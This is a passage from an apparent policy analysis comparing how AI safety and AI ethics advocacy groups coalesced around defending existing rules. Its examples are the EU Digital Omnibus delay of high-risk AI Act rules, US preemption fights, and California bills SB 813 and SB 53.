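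In Europe, the defensive campaign against the Digital Omnibus affected the two camps less evenly. The European Commission proposed this package of amendments in November 2025. That month, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions published a statement opposing the plans as a major retreat from digital rights. That many groups can sign a statement without the safety camp, so the number of signatories doesn't show that the two camps worked together.

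The campaign failed to stop the main change, which delayed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. The package's new bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate images met a demand many rights groups had made during the drafting of the Code of Practice. The duties of general-purpose model developers stayed on their original timetable.

The delay therefore mostly affected the rules that ethics advocates needed and did not touch the upper tier that safety advocates had fought for. A safety organisation with a small Brussels office had less reason to spend time on the Omnibus than if the Commission had proposed to postpone both. In the United States, preemption threatened both camps' laws in a single vote, so each had a direct interest in the other's success.

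### Whether defensive coalitions are broader

SB 813 offers the closest comparison because the same bill was the subject of both kinds of campaign. In 2025, TechEquity and its partners were defending the existing right to sue a careless developer, and they could cite both discrimination and catastrophe in one letter. In 2026, when the bill proposed new institutions, they were listed as neither supporters nor opponents. The comparison is imperfect because the bill had changed a great deal and the groups may have had more urgent work. Still, it is consistent with the idea that people agree more easily on keeping existing protections than on creating new institutions.

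The campaign against preemption is further evidence for this. It attracted far more organisations than the ten that supported SB 813, although a threat to all state AI laws was bound to get more attention than a technical bill about auditors.

The EU letters of 2022 and 2023 are exceptions, because safety and digital-rights organisations jointly demanded new duties for model developers. But the Commission had already drafted duties for high-risk systems, an advantage Californian advocates lacked, so the 2022 signatories could ask it to extend those duties instead of inventing their own system. A campaign for new rules may be nearly as easy to join as a defensive one if a draft already exists.

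The breadth of a coalition didn't decide whether it won. Broad coalitions defended state AI laws in Congress and the AI Act's timetable, but only the first succeeded. SB 53 and SB 813 became law with fewer advocates but with support from leading companies. How strong the opponents are, and whether they can accept some version of the rule, may matter more than how many groups sign on.

All of these campaigns protected rules that many groups already valued. An attempt to repeal SB 53 alone would be a harder test. DAIR or AI Now would gain little from saving a law on catastrophic risk, so their help in defending it would be good evidence of an alliance that goes beyond self-interest. So would a campaign by the Center for AI Safety to save Colorado's discrimination law.
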